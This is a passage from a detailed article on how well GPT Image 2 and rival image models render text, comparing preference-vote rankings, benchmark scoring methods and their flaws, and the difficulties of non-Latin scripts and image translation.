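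Arena's choice of which votes to count also affects the gaps between models' scores. Some users ask the image models for a written résumé or a video, or paste in a joke with no instruction. Arena used a language model to filter out such prompts, about 15% of the total, and recalculated the scores. Strong models rose and weak ones fell, because votes on these prompts had pulled the scores together. As a rough illustration, if 15% of votes were coin flips and the better model won 80% of the others, it would win 75.5% overall, which corresponds to a lead of about 196 points. Without the coin flips, its lead would be about 241 points.

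### Rankings since the launch

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a second blind vote, which differs mainly in its prompts. *Image Generators in the Arena*, an early description of the site, says the company supplies the prompt and picks the two models, so visitors only choose between the images. Around June 2026, the company's *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranked GPT Image 2 at high quality first, with 1,339 points. By late September, it was third with 1,171, behind the two versions of GPT Image 2.5.

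Artificial Analysis scores from different dates aren't directly comparable. GPT Image 2 fell from 1,339 to 1,171, but GPT Image 1.5 fell by a similar amount over the same months, from 1,265 to 1,105, so the drop doesn't mean that voters had turned against GPT Image 2. In September 2026, an open model called FLUX.2 [dev] had a score of exactly 1,000 with no margin of error, which suggests that Artificial Analysis had tied the scale to it. Midjourney v6 led the site with 1,176 points when *Image Generators in the Arena* appeared, five more than GPT Image 2 had in September 2026. By then, Midjourney v6 had fallen to 874.

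Gaps within one ranking are safer to use. The table converts several of them into predicted votes.

| Ranking | GPT Image 2 against | Gap in points | Predicted share for GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, launch | Nano Banana 2 with web search | +242 | 80% |
| Artificial Analysis, about June 2026 | Nano Banana 2 (preview) | +84 | 62% |
| Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | Nano Banana 2 | +47 | 57% |
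| Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | GPT Image 1.5 | +66 | 59% |
| Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | DALL·E 3 | +395 | 91% |
| Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | −24 | 47% |
| Arena, art prompts, November 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | −47 | 43% |

The first two rows compare nearly the same pair of models, but one site's results predict a lopsided win for GPT Image 2 and the other's a clear but smaller one. The difference is probably due in part to the prompts, since Arena's users write their own, and different voters and settings may also contribute. On both sites, people preferred GPT Image 2 to its main rival in the months after launch. The 80% figure applies to Arena's mix of prompts at launch and is not a general rate.

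GPT Image 2 probably kept first place on Arena into the summer. Microsoft's model entered in second place on 10 August, ahead of the models from Google, Meta and xAI, so the leader was most likely OpenAI's. By 29 November, OpenAI's successors to GPT Image 2 had overtaken it in at least one category. On art prompts, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with 1,422 points. GPT Image 2 at medium quality was fifth with 1,375, effectively tied with Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7, which was one point ahead (Arena, 2026). This category covers artistic styles and techniques such as Impressionism and stained glass, so it is a poor guide to performance on menus and infographics.

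The settings also differ. Arena's November entry is for medium quality, while Artificial Analysis tests GPT Image 2 at high quality and the 2.5 models at a setting called "max". GPT Image 2 at high quality costs more than five times as much as Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6, which Artificial Analysis lists at $38.90 per 1,000 images. MAI-Image-2.6 was 23 points behind in September, a gap at which voters would choose its image 47% of the time.

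### The wrong digit nobody reads

A vote between two images compares them with each other, not with the text the user asked for. If two images of a menu both contain a wrong price, one of them still wins. An Elo score therefore can't be converted into an error rate, however many votes support it.

Voters may also overlook mistakes. A model whose posters won 80% of votes on looks alone would lead by 241 points. If every poster had one wrong digit in the telephone number, and the tenth of voters who checked it all chose the other poster, the model would still win 72% of votes and lead by 164 points, although none of its posters would be usable. If only one poster in ten had the wrong digit, the lead would be 232 points. That loss of about nine points is no larger than the margin of error that Artificial Analysis gives for GPT Image 2's score, so a fault that makes a tenth of a model's posters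 unusable could have little effect on its ranking.

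## Measured accuracy on long English and Chinese texts

A benchmark, unlike a preference vote, uses fixed prompts and a scoring rule to compare each picture with the text its prompt requested. Researchers tested GPT Image 2 on several benchmarks in 2026. It ranked first on two that cover dense text, but its text scored 99 out of 100 on one and 71 on the other. Knowing how such scores are calculated helps make sense of the gap.

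### From a picture to a score

The older method starts with OCR, software that reads the text out of an image. A program then computes the edit distance between this reading and the requested text, meaning the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string puts long and short texts on the same scale:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer string)

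Counting edits is fairer than comparing the strings position by position. If a model draws "appuccino" instead of "cappuccino", the missing c moves every other letter one place earlier, and eight of the ten positions would be marked wrong. The edit distance is only 1, so the similarity is 0.9.

A telephone number can score 0.9 for similarity and still be useless. If a shop's poster shows 2025550197 instead of 2025550147, only one digit in ten is wrong, but nobody who dials the number will reach the shop. If this is the only mistake on a 1,000-character poster, the whole poster scores 0.999. A stricter rule that gives credit only for exact matches would score the number 0.

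OCR can itself also misread decorative lettering, split one sentence into two, or read straight across a two-column menu. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the last two problems by joining the pieces of recognized text in whichever order gives the lowest edit distance.

The newer method uses a model as a judge to rate the image against a written rubric. Such models handle messy scenes better, but they have learned what words normally look like and may read "cappucino" as "cappuccino". Liang and colleagues warn that this inflates accuracy scores. Willison's hidden-raccoon test showed a similar weakness when a model reported an animal it couldn't locate. OCR errors tend to lower a good image model's score, while a judge that misses spelling errors raises it. As a compromise, the developers of TextPecker, a reading model used in two of the benchmarks below, trained it to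 mark malformed characters instead of guessing what they should have been.

### A score of 99 from a model judge

*UltraText Bench* (October 2026) has 432 prompts for 24 kinds of scene, including shop signs, receipts, newspapers, dashboards and program code. Half the prompts are in English and half in Chinese, at three levels of difficulty. Each prompt includes all the text that should appear in the image, divided among four to twelve regions. At the hardest level, this text averages 2,387 characters in English and 744 in Chinese. Four images are generated for each prompt, for a total of 1,728 per model.

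The judge, a model called Q-Judger, receives the image together with the full text of every region, its rough position and the surface it belongs on. It returns six ratings from 0 to 100. The benchmark averages accuracy and completeness into text fidelity, averages position and layout into spatial quality, and keeps readability (clarity) and fit with the scene as they are. The overall score is:

0.60 × fidelity + 0.30 × clarity + 0.05 × spatial quality + 0.05 × scene quality

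One of the easier prompts describes a bakery with a shop sign, a tagline, a chalkboard of prices and a brass plate with the opening hours, totaling 423 characters. Q-Judger scored one of GPT Image 2's images for this prompt 85 for accuracy, 95 for completeness, 95 for readability, 90 for position, 95 for layout and 98 for scene fit. Accuracy and completeness average to a fidelity score of 90, and position and layout average to a spatial quality score of 92.5. After weighting, fidelity contributes 54 points, readability 28.5, spatial quality 4.6 and scene fit 4.9, for a total of about 92.

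These ratings are the judge's impressions. The rubric has no rule for counting characters, so an accuracy of 85 doesn't mean that 85% of the characters were right. Under the scoring formula, an image with an accuracy of 0 and full marks for everything else would still score 70.

| Model and quality setting | Overall | Text fidelity | Clarity | Hardest Chinese prompts | Hardest English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
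| GPT Image 2, low | 99.35 | 99.23 | 99.52 | 98.61 | 99.36 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 97.00 | 95.90 | 98.68 | 97.12 | 96.82 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 91.45 | 88.92 | 94.79 | 90.81 | 75.36 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro | 90.21 | 89.69 | 89.78 | 91.99 | 80.59 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 88.33 | 87.81 | 87.63 | 91.03 | 85.05 |
| GPT Image 1.5, high | 57.96 | 48.86 | 69.69 | 18.22 | 77.21 |
| GPT Image 1, high | 37.91 | 22.91 | 60.01 | 9.06 | 37.92 |

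Seedream comes from ByteDance and the Qwen models from Alibaba. The best model with openly available weights, Boogu-Image-0.1-Base, scored 77.89 overall.

OpenAI's older models ran at high quality but GPT Image 2 ran at low quality, and the paper doesn't explain why. Cost may have been a factor, since 1,728 square images cost about $10 at low quality and $365 at high.

Most of the improvement since GPT Image 1.5 was in Chinese. Averaged over the three levels, the older model scored about 89 in English and 27 in Chinese, while GPT Image 2 scored above 99 in both. The hardest Chinese prompts, on which GPT Image 1.5 scored 18, were less than a third as long as the hardest English ones.

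LongText-Bench, an older test with shorter texts and an independent scoring method, also shows that OpenAI's models had a serious problem with Chinese and that GPT Image 2 largely fixed it. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the technical report on a competing model, lists scores of 0.956 in English and 0.619 in Chinese for GPT Image 1 at high quality, and 0.960 and 0.961 for GPT Image 2.

The lead over Nano Banana 2 is much smaller, at 2.35 points. *UltraText Bench* reports no margins of error. It uses four images from each prompt, so the results are less independent than they would be if every image had its own prompt.

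### What a perfect rating can miss

Q-Judger gave GPT Image 2 full marks in all six categories for 1,440 of its 1,723 valid images (83.6%). The rest averaged about 96. OpenAI's safety filter blocked another five images. Because so many images received full marks, the score depends heavily on whether the judge detects small errors.

Q-Judger gave at least one image 100 in every category even though the block of code at the bottom right was visibly deformed and hard to read. The prompt requested 5,230 characters of program code, the longest text in the benchmark, and the image measured 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Even if the code had filled the whole image, each character would have had a square about 14 pixels wide. At low quality, the model also had only about one output token for every 26 characters.

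The judge also made the opposite mistake. A picture of a Chinese group chat plainly showed text related to the request, but Q-Judger rated both accuracy and completeness 0, for an overall score of 37.5. Such harsh ratings must be rare among GPT Image 2's results, because about 18 images with scores that low would account for its whole shortfall from 100.

Other examples contain real faults. On a shampoo bottle, the model drew the small print in detail but left out the product's name, and the image scored 91.6. On a shop front, it put the opening hours at the bottom left instead of the bottom right. In a street scene, it drew the heading "GREENFIELD COMMUNITY NOTICE" with malformed letters, and the image scored 42.4. *UltraText Bench* presents these as selected cases, so they show which errors occur but not how often.

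Only a comparison with human readers could establish how far to trust the judge. Ten people took part in a human evaluation, but the paper gives no figures for how well they agreed with Q-Judger or with one another. The published records also omit the judge's exact version. It is unknown how many of the 1,440 perfect ratings went to images without a wrong character.

### A score of 71 from a transcript

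A month later, Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues built a test from real designs (*TEXTCANVASBENCH*, 2026). They collected about 10,000 pictures from the web, kept 1,600, and turned each into a written description with a complete list of its text. The image model receives only the description and the list. Excluding spaces, the text ranges from 4 to 8,423 characters per picture, with a median of 240 and an average of 634.

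Each design has an English and a Chinese description, but the text to be drawn stays in its original language. The scores for "English prompts" and "Chinese prompts" therefore don't measure which language the model writes better. The paper doesn't break down its main scores by the language of the drawn text. It also doesn't specify a quality setting for GPT Image 2.

The benchmark reports four scores. The first two use TextPecker, which transcribes the text in the image and marks malformed characters. Glyph quality is higher when fewer characters are malformed, even if they are the wrong characters. The complete-text score uses edit distance to compare the transcript with all the text the prompt requested, and deducts points for missing, extra and repeated text.

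A vision model assigns the other two scores using checklists, with about 21 items per design for layout and style and 25 for meaning. The layout items cover position, reading order, size, orientation, colour and font. For meaning, the vision model checks whether facts, values and units are preserved and matched to the right things. A paraphrase passes if it keeps the meaning.

| Model, with English descriptions | Glyphs | Complete text | Layout and style | Meaning |
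|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 97.74 | 70.83 | 96.96 | 98.99 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 95.47 | 66.14 | 94.93 | 97.02 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 94.73 | 64.07 | 95.56 | 91.34 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 91.52 | 53.10 | 91.52 | 80.42 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo | 89.36 | 55.62 | 94.52 | 73.76 |
| Qwen-Image | 84.21 | 39.46 | 90.23 | 61.34 |

GPT Image 2 led all four columns, and its scores changed by at most half a point when the descriptions were in Chinese. Its lead over Google's Nano Banana Pro in glyph quality was inconsistent, though. When Zhaoqianqian and colleagues generated 200 of the longer designs three times, GPT Image 2 averaged 97.92 and Nano Banana Pro 97.40, but Nano Banana Pro scored higher in one of the three rounds. They didn't repeat the tests for the other three scores.

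The meaning score detects errors that don't show up in a transcript. To demonstrate this, the researchers swapped pieces of text in 24 of the original designs, so that every string was still present but labels stood beside the wrong items. The complete-text score changed by only 0.2 points, while the score for the swapped associations fell by 100. Boogu-Image made the same error in a generated image, where it drew the requested figures of 2.0% and 0.5% correctly but attached them to inflation instead of GDP growth. GPT Image 2 kept them with GDP growth.

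Human ratings are good evidence for the benchmark's ranking of the nine models. Six graduate students who read both languages rated 900 images without knowing which model had made them. Their ranking of the models correlated with the benchmark's at 0.983, where 1 means an identical order. This correlation can't confirm the figure of 71, because the ranking would be the same if every model's score were 20 points too low, and the paper doesn't publish the average human ratings.

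### More text and the facts inside it

Zhaoqianqian and colleagues also examined how the amount of text affected results for GPT Image 2, Qwen-Image and Boogu-Image. All three had lower complete-text scores on designs with more than 300 characters than on those with 101 to 300. The drop was smallest for GPT Image 2, whose glyph quality stayed fairly steady. Layout scores fell for all three as the number of separate pieces of text rose. The paper shows these trends only in charts, so exact figures aren't available.

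These groups contain different designs, so something other than length could explain the differences. A smaller experiment controls for that. The researchers wrote 12 scenes, six in each language, and fixed four core facts in each, such as the price of a dish and its unit. They requested about 256 or 1,024 characters of text in total, divided among 4 or 16 containers. Each model produced 48 images containing 192 core facts.

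GPT Image 2 got 189 of the 192 facts right, and Nano Banana Pro got 191. Increasing the text from 256 to 1,024 characters lowered GPT Image 2's accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. Half of the facts were in the longer versions, and 3 out of 96 is 3.1%, so all three errors probably occurred there. The same increase in length lowered Seedream 5.0 Pro's accuracy by 12.6 points and Boogu-Image's by 22.9. On one menu, Seedream changed a price of 12 yuan per skewer to 12 yuan per portion when the surrounding text grew, and such an error is easy to miss because the lettering was perfectly readable.

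At a success rate of 98.4% per fact, a design with 20 such facts would have all of them right about 73% of the time if errors were independent. This estimate is rough because it is based on three errors and one image per condition.

Neither benchmark's paper gives separate results for GPT Image 2 on posters, infographics and interfaces. The overall average is a poor substitute because these formats contain such different amounts of text. In TextCanvasBench, infographics average 1,324 characters and typically have 58 separate pieces of text. Posters and adverts average 261 characters and typically have 15 pieces, while interfaces average 329 characters and typically have 27. Since scores fall as text is added, GPT Image 2 probably does better than its average on posters and worse on dense infographics.

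### Why the two text scores differ

It is very unlikely that 29% of the requested text was wrong or missing, despite the complete-text score of 71, because the same images scored 99 for meaning. The checklist for meaning covers only 82% of the facts in the designs and would accept a paraphrase, but a model that garbled or dropped more than a quarter of its text could hardly keep nearly every fact, value and unit intact.

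Text length doesn't explain the difference either. The texts in *UltraText Bench* are typically longer, averaging 944 characters with a minimum of 278, while half the designs in TextCanvasBench have 240 characters or fewer.

A better explanation is that the complete-text score counts unrequested words as errors, whereas Q-Judger's rubric doesn't penalize them. Suppose a design calls for 240 characters, and the model draws all of them correctly but adds a few captions totaling 99 characters. The edit distance is 99 and the longer string has 339 characters, so the similarity is 0.71 even if nothing is misspelled.

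WeGenBench gives direct evidence that GPT Image 2 adds text the prompt did not request. Its 2,000 text prompts are half in English and half in Chinese, and they request only about 22 characters each. To separate additions from omissions, it reports recall, the share of requested characters that appear in the image, and precision, the share of drawn characters that the prompt requested, as well as edit distance. If a sign should read "OPEN DAILY" and the model draws "OPEN DAILY FRESH COFFEE", recall is perfect, but precision is 0.45 because only 9 of the 20 letters were requested.

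| Model | Edit similarity | Exact matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| GLM-Image | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

These precision and recall figures come from TextPecker. With ordinary OCR, GPT Image 2's recall rises to 0.92, but its precision stays low, at 0.50. Roughly speaking, the model drew more than one and a half characters for each one requested. The extra characters explain why it ranks second among 18 configurations for exactly matched pieces of text but trails far behind Seedream 4.5 in edit similarity.

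Liang and colleagues suggest that automatic prompt enhancement is responsible. Many systems expand a short prompt into a longer one before drawing, and the expansion can introduce slogans, labels or signs. They tested Baidu's ERNIE-Image-Turbo with and without enhancement, and the results support this explanation. With enhancement on, precision dropped from 0.71 to 0.61 and edit similarity from 0.70 to 0.60, while recall stayed at 0.86. They couldn't switch enhancement off in GPT Image 2, so the cause there remains an inference.

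Extra lettering on the other shops makes a street scene look more natural, but it is a fault on a client's poster. Invented text may matter less in dense designs, where the content specified in the prompt already fills most of the space. In WeGenBench, GPT Image 2's text accuracy was 0.67 on prompts with complex layouts and 0.58 on handwriting.

OCR errors probably also account for part of the gap. All 18 configurations in WeGenBench scored below 0.60 for exact matches, although the requested texts were short and most models drew them clearly. Liang and colleagues note that the measure marks correct text as wrong whenever OCR splits a sentence differently from the prompt. On English interface designs, which have small, tightly packed labels, no model scored above 0.55 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Those low scores may reflect OCR's difficulty with small print as well as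 the image models'.

The score of 99 is probably too high, because Q-Judger gave deformed code a perfect rating. Neither 99 nor 71 is the share of characters that GPT Image 2 gets right. The core-facts experiment is closer to what a user needs to know, but it covers only 48 images.

For the swap experiment, Zhaoqianqian and colleagues scored 24 of the original designs, which contain the right text by definition. They report how the complete-text score changed but not the starting score. That number would largely settle how to interpret GPT Image 2's 71, which would be close to perfect if the originals scored about 75 but a serious shortfall if they scored 99. The paper also doesn't say how many of the lost points came from missing, wrong or extra text.

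### Tests that GPT Image 2 does not win

On three older benchmarks, other models score higher, including some with openly available weights.

| Test | GPT Image 2 | Models with higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| CVTG-2K, words correct | 0.900 | GLM-Image 0.912, SenseNova-U1.5 0.948 |
| LongText-Bench, English | 0.960 to 0.964 | Nano Banana Pro 0.976, HiDream-O1-Image 0.979, SenseNova-U1.5 0.988 |
| OneIG-Bench, text | 0.840 | Nano Banana Pro 0.941, Qwen-Image-3.0 0.942, Qwen-Image-2512 0.986 |

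The SenseNova scores come from *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) and the OneIG-Bench scores from *WeLM-Image* (2026). Both papers and *HiDream-O1-Image* report on other image systems, which means many of these comparisons come from developers with their own models to promote.

CVTG-2K covers English text in adverts, posters, memes and street views. Each prompt has two to five pieces of text, according to *LLaDA-Image* (2026). The test uses OCR and counts a word as wrong if any letter is wrong, so GPT Image 2 scores lower on word accuracy (0.900) than on edit-distance similarity (0.952). GPT Image 1's word accuracy fell from 0.878 with two pieces of text to 0.822 with five, while GPT Image 2's rose from 0.890 to 0.904.

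*MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) considers LongText-Bench close to saturation for strong models. The benchmark's texts average only 120 characters, so the difference between scores of 0.96 and 0.98 is about two characters per image. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that the fast version of its own model scores well on the test despite visible flaws in dense layouts.

The published scores also vary too much to rank the leaders. Averaged over both languages, GPT Image 2 gets 0.961 in *Boogu-Image-0.1*, 0.972 in *WeLM-Image* and about 0.974 in the figures that Zhaoqianqian and colleagues collected. These scores differ by more than the 0.008 by which it trails Qwen-Image-3.0 in *WeLM-Image*. On Chinese text, GPT Image 2 leads with 0.983 in Zhaoqianqian and colleagues' table but trails HiDream's model, 0.961 to 0.978, in *HiDream-O1-Image*.

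GPT Image 2's low scores on OneIG-Bench are harder to dismiss. Its overall score, an average of five qualities, is 0.515, against 0.568 for Nano Banana Pro, partly because of low marks for style and for variety between images. But its text score of 0.840 is also low, ranking 19th of the 20 configurations in *WeLM-Image*, which does not explain the result. Unrequested text could be the cause here too, though the evidence for that is weak because ERNIE-Image-Turbo scored about the same on this test with and without prompt enhancement.

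A high score on OneIG-Bench doesn't mean a model can render dense text well. Qwen-Image-2512 has the best text score on that test, at 0.986, but it got 43 out of 100 on the hardest English prompts in *UltraText Bench*, where GPT Image 2 got 99. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues found that the rankings from the three older tests correlated with their human ratings at only 0.54 to 0.73. The rated images were made from their own prompts, which gives their benchmark an advantage in the comparison. But for someone choosing a model to render a page of text, those prompts are closer to the task than a sentence of 120 characters.

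## Text in other writing systems

The benchmarks that tested GPT Image 2 on long texts used English and Chinese, but Engadget reported that OpenAI also claimed gains in Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Bengali. A high score in English is weak evidence about any of these, because image models can fail in different ways in each script.

### What each script demands

*TextVerifier* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) puts the number of Chinese characters at six to eight thousand, built from smaller components arranged side by side, stacked or nested. The typical error is a character with one stroke too many or too few. This is easier to miss than a wrong letter in English, which usually produces a visible misspelling, because a Chinese headline with one malformed character still reads correctly at a glance.

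Wide spacing between characters also causes errors. *GlyphAtlas* (2026) describes a certificate whose two Chinese characters are far apart. Three older text-editing models filled the gap with a third or fourth character.

Japanese combines Chinese characters with two sets of syllable signs, some of which look almost alike. For example, シ (shi) and ツ (tsu) differ mainly in the angle and alignment of their strokes.

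Korean writing groups 24 basic letters into square blocks, one per syllable. If double letters and compound vowels are included, a block can have any of 19 opening consonants, 21 vowels and 28 endings (27 consonants or clusters, or nothing), which gives 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 possible blocks. Moving one short stroke from the right of a vertical line to the left turns 감 (persimmon) into 검 (sword).

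In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, consonants can merge, and most vowels attach to them as signs. The letters ka (क) and ssa (ष) become the single shape क्ष, which resembles neither of them. Computers store this shape as three codes: क, a joining sign called the virama (्), and ष. In ordinary software, the font and a layout program turn the three codes into one shape. An image model that draws its own letters has to learn the merged shape from pictures.

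The word शिक्षा (shiksha, "education") could easily appear on a school poster. It consists of six codes:

श + ि + क + ् + ष + ा

A reader sees only two units, शि and क्षा. The second code, the short i, appears to the left of the consonant it follows in speech, so the order on the page differs from the order in the string. If the model leaves out the join, it draws शिकषा, which isn't a Hindi word. It might also leave the virama visible, as in क् ष. Readers can decipher this, but it looks broken on a poster.

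A score can also make an error like the missing join look minor. शिकषा lacks one of the six codes in the correct word, so its edit-distance similarity to that word is 0.83, although one of the two units a reader sees is wrong. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026), a test of reading software, acknowledges that counting codes understates such structural errors. Bengali works on the same principle with different shapes. Some of its vowel signs have a part on each side of the consonant, as in কো (ko), where the consonant is ক.

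Arabic letters join, and many have four shapes, depending on whether they stand alone or at the beginning, middle or end of a joined group. Dots distinguish letters that otherwise look alike. بين means "between", but with two dots above the first letter instead of one below, it becomes تين, "figs". Arabic text runs right to left while the digits of a number run left to right, so a line on an Arabic menu changes direction at the price.

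Hebrew also runs from right to left, but its printed letters don't join. Five of them have a special form at the end of a word. The word שלום (shalom) ends with one of these forms, so a model that draws the word backwards puts that form at the beginning.

Vietnamese and Yoruba use Latin letters with added marks, sometimes two on one vowel, and an image model can easily lose one of these marks in small print. The Vietnamese ế has one mark for the vowel's sound and another for its tone. Without the dot under its vowel, mẹ (mother) becomes me (tamarind). Yoruba puts tone marks above vowels and dots below some of them, and ọkọ (husband) differs from ọkọ̀ (vehicle) by a single accent.

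### Translation changes the layout

Translating a poster also means adjusting its layout, because the text changes length. "Speed limit" has 11 characters, including the space. The German translation, Geschwindigkeitsbegrenzung, has 26 letters, and the Chinese, 限速, has two characters. A box that fits the English text is too narrow for the German and half empty with the Chinese.

Line-breaking rules differ too. A Chinese line can end after almost any character, but a full stop can't begin the next line. Thai also has no spaces between words, but a line should end only where a word does, so the designer has to recognize word boundaries. An Arabic version of a café's price list would normally put the drinks on the right and the prices on the left. If a model writes every line correctly in Arabic but leaves the columns in place, the layout is still wrong.

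Japanese and traditional Chinese layouts can also run vertically, in columns read from right to left. Google's Nano Banana Pro had trouble with these layouts. *Synth-JDoc* (2026), a project that generated Japanese documents for training OCR software, found that the model couldn't produce multi-column documents with vertical text. In the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, the same model put the couplets of a 40-character Chinese poem in the wrong order, a mistake that a check of individual characters would miss.

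The results for GPT Image 2 come from *InfoEdit* (2026), which tests edits to infographics, such as expanding a text or fitting the design to a new page shape. GPT Image 2 was the best model tested, but all 12 of its scores were lower when the infographics were in Chinese, by 1.4 to 6.5 points out of 100. One type of error it made, called "No Re-layout", was to treat the infographic as a flat picture instead of rearranging it for a new page shape. A translation that changes the length or direction of the text also needs this kind of rearrangement.

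### The same posters in 12 languages

*MULTITEXTEDIT* (May 2026) compares how image-editing models handle different languages. It uses 300 poster templates from the design site Canva, each made in 12 languages, for 3,600 cases. The background and the requested edit stay the same across languages, and the instructions are always in English, so only the language of the text in the picture varies.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, drafted the translations. Native speakers corrected them and flagged text that clashed with the layout or covered other elements, which shows that a translation can spoil a design before any image model is used. The annotators also edited every poster by hand to provide a correct version for comparison.

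A model judge rates each result from 0 to 5 on five qualities: following the instruction, text accuracy, blending with the picture, leaving the rest unchanged, and script fidelity. Script fidelity covers accents, joined shapes, writing direction and stray letters from other scripts. To rate it, the judge copies out the expected and the drawn text, then compares them, ignoring the rest of the picture.

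The OpenAI model in the test was GPT Image 1.5, not GPT Image 2. It averaged 4.05 in English and 3.53 in the other languages. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 4.10 and 4.00, so a strong model could already do nearly as well in other languages as in English.

The scores for individual languages are averages over 12 model settings, many of them weak. The drops are in points on the 0–5 scale.

| Language | Average score | Drop from English, overall | Drop in text accuracy | Drop in script fidelity |
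|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.98 | – | – | – |
| Dutch | 2.80 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Spanish | 2.80 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Chinese | 2.68 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Japanese | 2.55 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 1.03 |
| Vietnamese | 2.54 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 2.44 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| Korean | 2.44 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Bengali | 2.29 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.17 |
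| Arabic | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| Hebrew | 2.13 | 0.86 | 1.17 | 1.55 |

The amount of training text alone can't explain this order. *MULTITEXTEDIT* classes Yoruba as the only low-resource language of the 12, yet Yoruba lost less overall than Korean, Russian or Arabic. Its familiar Latin letters probably helped. In Yoruba and Vietnamese, script fidelity fell about twice as much as text accuracy, as one would expect if models drew the letters but lost the accents.

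The average drop across models poorly predicts the drop for any one model. Hebrew had the largest average drop and the most variation between models, and the table doesn't show how much of GPT Image 1.5's loss came from Hebrew. That model's results also don't apply to GPT Image 2, which writes Chinese far better.

The edits also require little writing. Only 85 of the 300 posters need new or replacement words. For the rest, the model has to delete, recolour, move, resize or restyle existing text. In one example, the longest text it has to write is "Oké!". A model could do well on such edits and still fail to write a page of Hebrew correctly.

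Native speakers checked the judge on 20 pictures per language, 240 in all. Their agreement with it was 0.76 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and it was between 0.67 and 0.78 in every language. That supports using the judge for broad comparisons. But only one speaker rated each picture, so it's unclear how closely two native readers would have agreed. The figures also combine pictures from all the models, so they don't show how well the judge agreed with speakers on any single model.

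### Two Chinese prompts chosen by a competitor

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* compares Chinese lettering by GPT Image 2 and five other models, including Alibaba's own, on two prompts that Alibaba chose.

One prompt was for an ink painting with the full text of the *Preface to the Orchid Pavilion*, a famous fourth-century work of 324 characters. The text had to run in vertical columns from right to left, in the small handwriting of its author, the calligrapher Wang Xizhi. According to the Qwen team, GPT Image 2 drew the characters far too small and made frequent errors, while Qwen-Image-2.0 made hardly any errors.

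The other prompt describes a winter street in Beijing with a calligraphy shop and a florist. The signs carry Alibaba's name and slogans, and a snowman holds a board announcing the release of Qwen-Image-2.0. GPT Image 2 wrote the main signs but filled the vertical posters and small details with what the Qwen team calls "largely illegible gibberish". The prompt asks for three vertical works inside the shop to be only vaguely recognizable. If those are the posters the Qwen team means, the prompt asked for some of the illegibility.

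These pictures show that GPT Image 2 can fail on long Chinese text. They don't show how often it fails, because a company promoting its own model had every reason to pick prompts on which its model did best. They also seem to conflict with *UltraText Bench*, where GPT Image 2 got almost full marks on Chinese texts more than twice as long as the preface. Handwriting may explain part of the difference, because GPT Image 2 also did worse on handwriting than on complex layouts in WeGenBench. A lenient judge in *UltraText Bench* may explain some of the rest.

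The Qwen team also presents a page of images with text in many languages. All of the images come from Qwen-Image-2.0, so they can't be used to compare it with GPT Image 2 in languages other than Chinese.

### Translating the words in a picture

A teacher might upload an English diagram and ask for a Bengali version. The system would have to read the labels, translate them and draw them back in the right places. If each step succeeds for 95% of labels, and errors are independent, about 86% of labels would be correct after all three steps (0.95³). All the labels in a ten-label diagram would be correct only about 21% of the time.

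Research on image translation has concentrated on the first two steps. For *IMGMT*, Uramová, Petrov and colleagues (2026) collected 35,612 pairs of matching diagrams, maps and infographics from Wikimedia Commons, in 129 languages. The labels average only nine characters, and about 60% of those the researchers could classify are names. Their tools can also score a translated picture, but the researchers left that for future work and tested no image generator.

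The results still show that a diagram might go wrong in translation, before the drawing starts. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, translated labels into English, and the output was scored with chrF, which measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. The average score was 57.7 out of 100, compared with 54.6 for diagrams in Devanagari, 41.9 for those in the Bengali script and 35.9 for those in Arabic script.

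For Arabic, the model transcribed the letters better than average but was much worse at locating the text. A system with that weakness could translate a label correctly but attach it to the wrong part of the diagram. The Arabic result rests on only 13 image pairs and the Bengali result on 22. Korean, Japanese and Hebrew had three pairs each, too few to support any conclusion.

*VISTA-Bench* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests translation on 2,228 pictures in 22 languages, including menus, road signs and textbook pages. It too scores only the translated text, not the layout or quality of a translated picture. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 77.6 out of 100 for translation quality but only 51.2 when the original was in Burmese. Burmese was the weakest source language for all six models with results for each language.

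They also had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, transcribe the pictures and group related text, and recorded how often human annotators corrected it. In ten widely used languages, annotators changed the text or the grouping in an average of 42.7% of pictures. Many of these changes may have been small, but they show that working out which words belong together is still unreliable in common languages.

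### When the reading software is weak

Automatic benchmarks depend on software that can read the script being tested. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 reading models on correctly drawn sentences in 158 scripts. The table shows the percentage of sentences that three of these models each transcribed with errors in at most 5% of the characters.

| Script | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | dots.ocr | GPT-4.1 |
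|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100 | 76 | 93 |
| Japanese | 98 | 88 | 98 |
| Latin | 95 | 92 | 83 |
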